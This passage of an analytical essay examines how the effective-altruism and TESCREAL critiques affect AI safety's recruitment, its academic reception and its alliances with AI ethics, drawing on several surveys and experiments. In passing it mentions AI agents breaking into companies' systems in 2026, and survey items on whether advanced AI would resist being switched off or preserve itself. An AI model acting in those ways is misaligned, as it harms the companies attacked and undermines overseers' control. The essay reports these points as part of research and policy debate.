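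The federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes much further than either. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders, who has spent his career attacking the political power of billionaires, adopted the most radical demand of a cause that billionaires had paid for. The libertarian magazine *Reason* opposed the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), and the complaint in that title is about how much the bill would ban.

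Some on the left will work towards similar ends without sharing the fear. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks the idea may help a movement against big technology companies. Such an alliance could be large and still split when its members have to choose between, for example, breaking up Anthropic and putting its models under government control.

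### Why the signatures prove so little

None of these statements mentions effective altruism, so there is no similar statement in EA's language to compare them with. They also differ in their requests and dates. The people who signed in November 2026 had seen AI agents break into other companies' systems, which nobody had seen in 2023. Any of these differences could explain why one statement drew a broader range of signatories than another.

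Refusals are even harder to study, because most people who decline an invitation say nothing in public. Hinton and Bengio are not among the named signatories of the statement on Anthropic. They may have disagreed with it, disliked its tone or never received an invitation. A politician who stays away because of EA's reputation might also give a more respectable reason, such as vague wording. We also can't tell from a famous person's signature whether they would later testify for a bill or persuade a colleague to vote for it.

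Organisers could learn more by asking the people who turn them down. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* comes close to this. It is a LessWrong post by people who had circulated a statement among alignment researchers, mostly outside the big AI companies. Some of the researchers agreed with the statement but declined to sign it, and the post answers their objections, conceding that some are reasonable. These researchers already knew the field and its donors well, yet even those who agreed with the statement did not reliably sign it.

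## Who works on AI safety, what they believe and who stays away

By Torres's stricter definition, a TESCREAList endorses most or all of the seven ideologies. Researchers can survey people who work on AI safety to find out whether they fit that definition. It is harder to find out whether the label keeps people out of the field, because a survey of those who work in it is unlikely to include anyone the label has put off.

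### Beliefs about the long-term future

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and about 125 alignment researchers in separate surveys in 2024. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and it gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The survey of effective altruists was open only to people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes and did not do technical alignment work.

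About 25% of the effective altruists surveyed agreed that longtermist causes should be EA's "primary focus", while about 45% disagreed. About 30% agreed that they had a positive view of the movement's shift towards these causes, and 35% disagreed. On average, they found global health and animal welfare more promising than work on AI risk, though most thought that work was at least somewhat promising.

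AE Studio also asked people to guess how the rest of their community would answer. The effective altruists expected much more enthusiasm for longtermism than the survey found among them. They also overestimated how highly others in their community valued intelligence compared with qualities such as hard work and getting on with people, by a factor of about 2.5. The IQ-obsessed longtermist is therefore partly a stereotype that effective altruists have of one another, which is a reason to be cautious about any insider's account of what everyone else in the movement thinks, including Torres's and Olvera's.

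Their guesses did match the priorities of large funders, who spend heavily on existential risk. Members may have assumed that other members shared those priorities. This fits Gebru and Torres's claim that the ideology is strongest among the people who fund the work, but it is also evidence against assuming that ordinary effective altruists are longtermists.

David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the much larger EA Survey, disputed the finding. He argued that the movement is divided on longtermism and that its most committed members give AI the highest priority. He suspected that the word "promising" made people think of young causes with room to grow, and that someone could put AI first without wanting it to be the whole movement's primary focus.

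The 2024 EA Survey mostly supports him. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. Highly engaged respondents wanted 39% of resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among less engaged respondents.

*EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that in an earlier round of the survey, 46% of respondents agreed, and 37% disagreed, that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. Only 27% agreed that most of the value in the future will come from digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and 43% disagreed. Answers had barely changed by 2024. So even among effective altruists, only a minority hope for the posthuman future that Torres describes. But Ballan reports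 that people who accepted the statements about the long-term future and digital minds tended to give AI risk a higher priority, and that people who wanted EA to defer to mainstream experts tended to give it a lower one.

### Libertarians and accelerationists

Among the people AE Studio surveyed, alignment researchers were less progressive than effective altruists and scored higher on a "liberty" scale, which includes resistance to government control. A critic who associates AI safety with tech libertarianism could fairly cite this. But roughly two-thirds of the researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, the opposite of what accelerationists want.

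The question combined a pause with a slowdown, so nobody can tell how many would support a full pause. The level of support also depended on who counted as a researcher. One reader who filtered the data found support of about 55% among those who had published a paper and 75% among those who had not. The same reader had filled in the survey partly to raise money for a training programme, AI Safety Camp, and doubted whether that level of involvement was enough to make someone an alignment researcher.

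Most of the researchers did not expect AGI within five years, though they thought their colleagues did. Those answers date from 2024 and may well have changed, because AI has advanced so much since then. Safety researchers differ sharply from other AI experts on how seriously to take catastrophe, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) confirms, but someone can fear a catastrophe without holding any of the seven ideologies.

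The demographic figures below come from the 2024 EA Survey, AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers and LessWrong's 2023 survey of its users. The surveys use different political categories, so small differences between their results mean little.

| | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers | LessWrong users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | About 125 | 558 |
| Men | 69% | 84% | 76% |
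| White | 75% | Not reported | 79% |
| Age | Average 32 | Mostly under 30 | Average 31 |
| On the left | 70% | About 55% "progressive" | 61% liberal, social democrat or socialist |
| Libertarian | 7% | Not reported | 25% |
| On the right | 4.5% | 4 people | 2% conservative |

Tech libertarianism describes LessWrong much better than it describes effective altruism. The two communities also overlap less than their critics often assume. In the LessWrong survey, 28% of users called themselves effective altruists, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no.

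Forlini thinks effective altruists' age, education and whiteness make them easy to caricature as an elite. The caricature has some basis, since about 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. The near-absence of conservatives is a bigger problem for AI safety, because a Republican senator who suspects that its advocates don't share his voters' values would usually be right.

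EA probably doesn't explain the shortage of women in alignment research. AE Studio's EA sample had about two men for every woman, while its sample of alignment researchers had almost nine. Many of the researchers come from computing, which has a similar shortage.

### The ideologies that surveys leave out

No survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether they are extropians or cosmists. The community surveys don't ask about transhumanism or singularitarianism by name either, though some ask about related beliefs. So there is no direct measure of support in the field for four of the seven movements in the acronym.

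Older surveys of neighbouring groups give some clues, although the respondents were not AI safety researchers. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports a survey in which almost half of respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither. Many people accepted one idea and rejected the other, even though the survey included questions written by a transhumanist association.

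When LessWrong's 2016 survey asked whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, could work in principle, 49% said yes, 43% maybe and 8% no, according to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four*. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* adds that users who identified with EA were more interested in cryonics than those who did not. So there was sympathy for transhumanist ideas on the site at the time. But thinking that a frozen brain might be recoverable is a view about biology, and people can hold it without being committed to filling the galaxy with digital people.

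A cheap survey could fill this gap. It could ask a few hundred AI safety researchers whether they would welcome machines replacing humanity, whether parents should select embryos for intelligence, and whether these views influenced their choice of career. The questions should describe the beliefs without labels, because someone might hold an extropian's views without having heard the word.

### How people enter the field

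The best-known account of recruitment is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Ahmed and colleagues. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and argue that four activities hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether the technology is ethical. She joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate the future of humanity and how to do the most good. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. She realises only later that the community that influenced her decisions is also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

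Ahmed and colleagues say that this approximates a real path. It helps explain how someone could absorb EA's assumptions without deciding to join EA. It would also explain some of the agreement among AI safety researchers, who may have read the same books at the same age. But describing the path cannot show how many people take it, or how many were already worried about AI when they joined the student group.

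Universities also seem to matter less than they did. In the EA Survey, undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. Recent members were about 28 on average when they first got involved, compared with about 25 for the earliest members.

Career advice reaches many more people than any student group. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* credits the organisation with more than ten million readers and over 3,000 significant changes of career plan. 80,000 Hours made AGI its explicit focus in 2025, though at least one staff member has argued that it should also keep directing people to the EA community. Coefficient Giving provides about 80% of its funding, so the same donor can fund every step from the first article a person reads about AI risk to a paid research job.

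Training programmes are often the next step. MATS, one of the largest, pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Longterm Wiki reports that 78% of MATS alumni work on alignment. It also reports that Anthropic hires more than 40% of the people on its own fellowship, which pays $2,100 a week. That hiring rate gives some support to Williams's worry about ties to the industry.

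In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 28.5% of users said they had come to the forum through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long piece of fan fiction, and only 4% through an effective altruist site. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and how users vote posts up or down. This keeps out many low-quality posts, but it may also discourage newcomers who write in an unfamiliar style or start from different assumptions.

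Hiring can have the same effect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Many employers share this preference, but in a small field it favors people who already go to the right parties, so an outsider with no objection to EA could still miss out.

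### Growth and losses since FTX

FTX's collapse damaged effective altruists' confidence in their movement. In a survey from December 2023 and January 2024, Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers found that satisfaction with the EA community had declined. Among dissatisfied respondents, 22% complained about the choice of causes and 16% specifically about too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism. Some effective altruists think AI safety has harmed their movement, though critics usually ask how much the movement has harmed AI safety.

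The 2024 EA Survey also had 42% fewer respondents than *EA Survey 2022*, which had 3,567. Some of the missing people may have left the movement, and others may just have been tired of surveys. The share of respondents on the left also fell, from 77% to 70%, and one reader suggested that left-wing members had quit over the scandals.

Rethink Priorities tested this by tracing individuals who had given an e-mail address or logged in. It could not find 77% of the left-wing respondents from 2022 in the 2024 data, but the shares were similar for the centre-left (73%) and centrists (74%). Among left-wing people who answered again, 27% now called themselves centre-left. So the change seems to come more from people describing themselves differently than from left-wing people leaving. The few right-wing respondents were somewhat more likely to be missing in 2024.

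AI safety grew during the same years. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. It estimates that technical staff had grown by 21% a year since 2020 and other staff by 30%. At those rates, the field roughly tripled in five years, a period that included the FTX bankruptcy and the first two years of the TESCREAL critique.

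Applications grew much faster. Transformer reports that those to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, making the program almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Neither FTX nor the critics caused a general shortage of recruits. But ChatGPT would have drawn people into the field whatever anyone thought of effective altruists.

The size of the field is also a poor measure of the label's effect. A programme with many qualified applicants for each place can lose half of them and still fill every place, but the loss would change who gets in. If the people put off were mostly conservatives, or students interested in racial bias, the field would be just as large but narrower, and its members would find it harder to win allies among the people who stayed away.

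### People who never joined

Every survey described so far has a selection problem, because it reaches only people who joined. Asking members whether EA's reputation bothers them misses the people who stayed away because of it.

Growth in applications can hide from organisers how many people EA's reputation puts off. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 students would like to work on AI safety and the reputation puts off 10% of them, leaving 900 applicants. A few years later AI is in the news every day, 36,000 students are interested, and the reputation puts off half. Applications have risen 20-fold, to 18,000, but the number of people put off has risen 180-fold, from 100 to 18,000.

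Personal accounts suggest that some people do stay away, though not always for the reasons Gebru and Torres would expect. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes hearing a prominent effective altruist speak at a college near the farm where he worked. The speaker used the thought experiment of a child drowning in a shallow pond, from which Singer concludes that we have as much duty to save a distant stranger as a child in front of us. Levov had just struggled through a class on Hegel and found the scheme's simplicity "especially insulting". Back at the farm, he and his friends attacked it during a walk in the garden.

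He tried hard to forget the argument but kept thinking about it, and in October 2025 he went to an EA conference in New York. A survey taken on the day of the talk would have counted him as lost, but by the conference he might have been counted as a member. He had disliked being told that ethics was simple, and his objection had nothing to do with eugenics, AI or Bankman-Fried.

An experiment could measure how common such reactions are and whether the link to EA causes them. Researchers could advertise a real fellowship funded by Coefficient Giving to machine-learning students, with the same work, salary and location for everyone. A randomly chosen third would see only those details. Another third would also read that the funder grew out of effective altruism, and the rest would read that plus a short summary of the critics' case. The researchers would compare how many students in each group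 started an application. To be fair to applicants, the researchers should use the form to tell all of them who the funder is before they submit it.

If 10% of students would normally apply, the researchers would need about 435 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%, and about 3,200 in each group for the same chance of detecting a fall to 8%. A small study that found no effect would therefore rule out a halving of applications but not a loss of one applicant in five. Students also talk to one another, so it would be safer to give everyone in a department the same version, but that would require an even larger sample.

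The researchers should record each student's politics, sex and research interests before showing the advertisement. A fall of two percentage points would hardly matter to a programme with far too many applicants if it were spread evenly over all students, but if it were concentrated among conservatives, or among students who want to work on discrimination, the label would be deterring the people AI safety most needs for a broader coalition.

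## How academic researchers receive AI safety

Most AI researchers do not work on AI safety, but they review its papers, advise governments and teach the students whom safety researchers hope to recruit. They are also well placed to judge the technical case for AI safety, so it matters whether those who reject it doubt the forecasts or dislike the people and groups associated with the field.

### How worried AI researchers are

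AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023. It received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Seventy per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

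The survey also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

The newest large survey seems at first to contradict this. In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment or control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The paper presents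 the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

The two results are compatible. Most AI researchers don't dismiss the risk of extinction, but they don't rank it first. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, too, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other danger on the list.

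The results of both surveys depend on who chose to answer. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, while the London team got usable responses from about 4% of those it invited. Self-selection can make a big difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median member of an audience at Harvard put the risk at 40–60% before the event.

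In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Katja Grace, who led it, replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. She also found that people who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed AI safety supporters did not produce the result, but it also means that some of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that even specialists have no standard method for calculating such a number. The 5% is therefore more useful as a measure of researchers' attitudes than as a forecast.

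AI researchers' support for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap may overstate the change. The 2026 hacks by AI agents could also have changed researchers' minds, regardless of their views on effective altruists.

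### What the sceptics object to

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a much smaller survey that examined people's reasons more closely. Severin Field, a fellow on an AI research programme in Cambridge, e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics and about a tenth from AI safety researchers.

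Field's survey respondents fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated, which means that many respondents held both views.

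Many respondents were unfamiliar with basic concepts of AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Respondents who knew about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to think we could always just turn a misbehaving AI off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest).

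Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would also make the better-informed less sceptical. The link was also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

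Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including one by Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. Readers liked Russell's passage best, but none clearly changed their beliefs. A longer course might do more. The AI safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that they also lack relevant knowledge.

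Ideology hardly comes up in this research. Field based his survey statements on the main objections in 42 interviews with AI experts, from a set that the researcher Vael Gates began in March 2022. Those objections included doubts about whether AGI was close and whether machines would have their own goals, but nothing about effective altruism or transhumanism. However, Gates started before FTX collapsed and before anyone had coined the term TESCREAL. Ideological objections could have become common later, and a survey without a question about them could easily miss that.

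Respondents could raise the bundle critique in their own words, and Field published a selection of their comments. Some doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI. Others feared unethical companies more than rogue machines. One respondent came closest to the bundle critique by complaining that a passage "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking" as Kurzweil's books. The respondent was objecting to extending a trend line until it reaches human-level intelligence, and that objection applies regardless of who does it.

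The London survey suggests the same. Among researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry and 1% named existential risk or alignment. Among those who thought it was inevitable, 2% named hype and 5% named existential risk or alignment. The survey team sorted the answers into 51 categories, none of them for effective altruism or longtermism. But the questions were about AI, not the people who warn of it, so respondents had little reason to mention either movement.

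Effective altruism came up in the argument over the AI Impacts survey, which some of the movement's funders helped pay for. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says that "EA's reputation is deteriorating". The AI researchers the magazine quotes by name mainly criticise the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and some required respondents to assume that somebody would build human-level AI. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. He also thought such speculation distracted from more urgent problems.

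Grace told the magazine that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but said she had written at length on the arguments against expecting extinction. She later said that money for such surveys was easy to find, so she had little reason to please any funder. That is a fair answer to the charge of rigging the results. But without effective altruists' money, researchers might have answered fewer questions about extinction and more about surveillance.

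Some of the best-known academic sceptics make arguments that don't involve ideology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and that it may come to automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect the slow pace at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects, and they think AI performs much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. AI safety researchers could answer these arguments only with evidence about how quickly AI is spreading and what it can do, not by cutting their ties to effective altruism.

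### Safety research without existential risk

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), the computer scientist Bálint Gyevnár and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue against treating AI safety as mainly a project to prevent extinction. They say this framing can shut out researchers who want AI to be safe for other reasons, mislead the public about what safety researchers do, and turn people who doubt forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general. They find the problem particularly worrying for people who build safe systems but don't share the outlook of rationalists, effective altruists or longtermists.

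One review of what safety research covers searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". It also followed citations from 11 influential papers. Of the 2,783 papers left after removing duplicates, it kept the 383 that focused on AI, gave safety as a motivation and offered lessons beyond a single application.

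Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the AI safety papers they reviewed into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a classifier unreliable. Others dealt with attackers who feed a system misleading inputs, or with robots that try something dangerous while learning. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of existing safety engineering for aircraft and medicines.

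The review's method partly produced this result. Searching for "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning research. The review also acknowledges that it left out LessWrong and most preprints, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. So it shows that plenty of safety research does not depend on existential risk, but it does not show how much of the field is concerned with that risk.

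It can't show researchers' private motives either. One of the 11 papers they started from was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author was Dario Amodei. Someone who fears extinction can write a useful paper about an ordinary engineering problem, and a colleague who thinks that fear is silly can still use the results.

The broader definition is attractive for building alliances because nobody has to accept a forecast before working on a safer system. But if every improvement in reliability counts as AI safety, a company could point to its work on noisy data when asked how it would keep control of a system smarter than its staff.

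### A dispute among people who study existential risk

Some of the most serious criticism has come from researchers who think existential risk deserves study. Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp were early-career researchers in the field when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call the study of global catastrophes "vital" but argue that existing methods are inadequate and might even increase the danger. They complain of vague definitions, poor tools for assessing risk and too little room for people with different values. They also warn that exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe can be dangerous.

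Cremer and Kemp mainly criticized what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism. This resembles TESCREAL, but they said they agreed with parts of all three philosophies and asked readers to judge arguments separately from the people who made them.

Cremer wrote that she and her co-author had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen because they expected scepticism. Some reviewers helped to improve it. Others, often senior scholars, told them privately that people who criticised leading effective altruists could lose their funding, and some tried to stop publication. According to Cremer, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

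MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear this and offered to fund or otherwise support detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another defender called the movement unusually open to criticism and asked who else had suffered serious consequences for criticising it. Critics answered that the lack of other examples proved little, because people who are afraid to publish their criticism leave no public record of it.

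Cremer's account gives only one side and does not name the people who applied the pressure. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. But researchers can keep quiet even if donors punish no one, and their silence makes the field look more united than it is. An anonymous survey of grantees could measure how many have withheld a criticism. MacAskill's offer would be more convincing with a public list of the critics who received money.

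### Whether acceptance grew despite the critique

In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites. A year later *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) describes the question of extinction as having moved from the margins into mainstream scientific debate.

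Established institutions, including the Royal Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, also reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They thought the report worth reviewing, though they did not necessarily agree with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) drew on dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies. Seven members of its steering committee, including Bengio and Russell, had also co-written the article in *Science*, so the two publications are not independent endorsements.

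In the AI Impacts surveys, the share of researchers who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in October 2023. Almost all of the measured growth came before FTX collapsed and before the TESCREAL critique. The small rise afterwards is too uncertain to interpret, because only 263 people answered the question in 2022 and the true change could be anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about eight. ChatGPT also came out between the last two surveys and may have offset some damage from the FTX scandal.

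Silva and Oduro found that the number of conference papers on AI safety grew up to 2025, which suggests that reviewers did not treat the subject as disreputable. But language models had also made many safety problems practical, and companies were paying people to solve them, so researchers could publish on AI safety without trusting the people who founded the field.

The ideological critique seems to have made little difference to most machine-learning researchers. Those who reject AI safety's warnings usually give technical reasons, and many may never have heard of TESCREAL. The critique has had more influence on people who study technology and society. In that field, O'Donovan and colleagues cite the study of AI safety's "epistemic culture" when they complain that AI safety neglects immediate harms, and they note that the AI Impacts survey came from an organisation focused on existential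 risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe an atmosphere so divisive that some researchers question whether the AI safety community has contributed anything distinctive. These critics are a small part of academic AI, but they include many of the people AI safety researchers would need as partners on discrimination, surveillance or labour.

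## Alliances between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers who keep their distance from AI safety often argue that focusing on existential risk diverts attention, money and political will from the present harms of AI. This distraction argument does not depend on claims about eugenics or effective altruism. Even a committed transhumanist could make it, because faulty software is already leading police to arrest the wrong people. If the argument is right, the two fields are competitors, and AI safety advocates could cut every tie to effective altruism and still gain few allies in AI ethics.

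### The letters of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a six-month pause. It supported its warning of profound risks by citing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Its authors included Bender, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell had overseen research on ethical AI at Google.

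The open letter calling for a pause on AI development cited *Stochastic Parrots*, but the paper's authors did not welcome the citation. Their reply of 31 March, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attacks the organisers' longtermism and disagrees with them about where the danger comes from. It blames the harms on "the acts of people and corporations" that use automated systems, and asks regulators for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the problems they consider urgent: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproducing oppression and polluting public information, and a few people gathering too much power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype"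 overshadowed them.

Others made similar complaints. In Reuters's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West said the letter's focus on hypothetical risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement people needed immediately.

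The organisers did raise some present concerns in their letter. They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and they called for watermarks, audits and legal liability. But they did not mention discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of data workers, which AI ethics researchers had spent years documenting. On the day of the reply, the organisers responded to these concerns in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They pointed to their support for the EU's AI Act, named discrimination and several other harms, and wrote that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". They would have been more persuasive if they had put this in the letter.

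The split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers was never complete. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, and Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, both signed the letter.

### The distraction argument premise by premise

The argument has three premises:

1. The attention, money and political will available for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Warnings about existential risk take some of them away from present harms.
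3. Present harms have a better claim to them.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls the feared result "deferred justice". Marginalised people, who bear most of the present harms, would have to wait for help until someone had dealt with a speculative danger.

The total money and time spent on AI's harms can grow, even though each dollar or hour can be spent only once. For example, a parliament might hold ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If warnings of extinction then made AI a bigger political issue, the parliament might hold 24 hearings the next year, half of them about extinction. Present harms would get 12 hearings instead of ten, although their share would fall by half. A critic would see the warnings as a distraction if they measured the share of hearings on present harms, but as a benefit if they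 measured the number.

Critics also need to explain how warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. One suggestion is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry more about extinction. They also question whether extra investment would distract anyone, since AI companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. More investment could still make present harms worse by putting more faulty products on the market, but that is a separate objection from distraction.

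In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender argue that present harms should come first, listing wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Their position is easy to sympathise with because these harms are already happening. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could agree that all these harms are real and still want to spend more on preventing extinction. Calling that spending a distraction assumes that the risk is too small to justify it, which is what the two fields disagree about.

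### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

The best evidence on how warnings about existential risk from AI affect readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

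Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

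The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

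| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

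If the warnings distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. Only one did, in the second experiment, and the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

People can evidently worry about both dangers at once. But no one had to choose between them in these ratings, and a person who rates both nine out of ten may have time to campaign about only one. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news.

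Hoes and Gilardi tested the second premise only as it applies to the public. Critics are at least as worried about how foundations, ministers and university departments divide their money and time, which the experiments cannot show. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, draws the same distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

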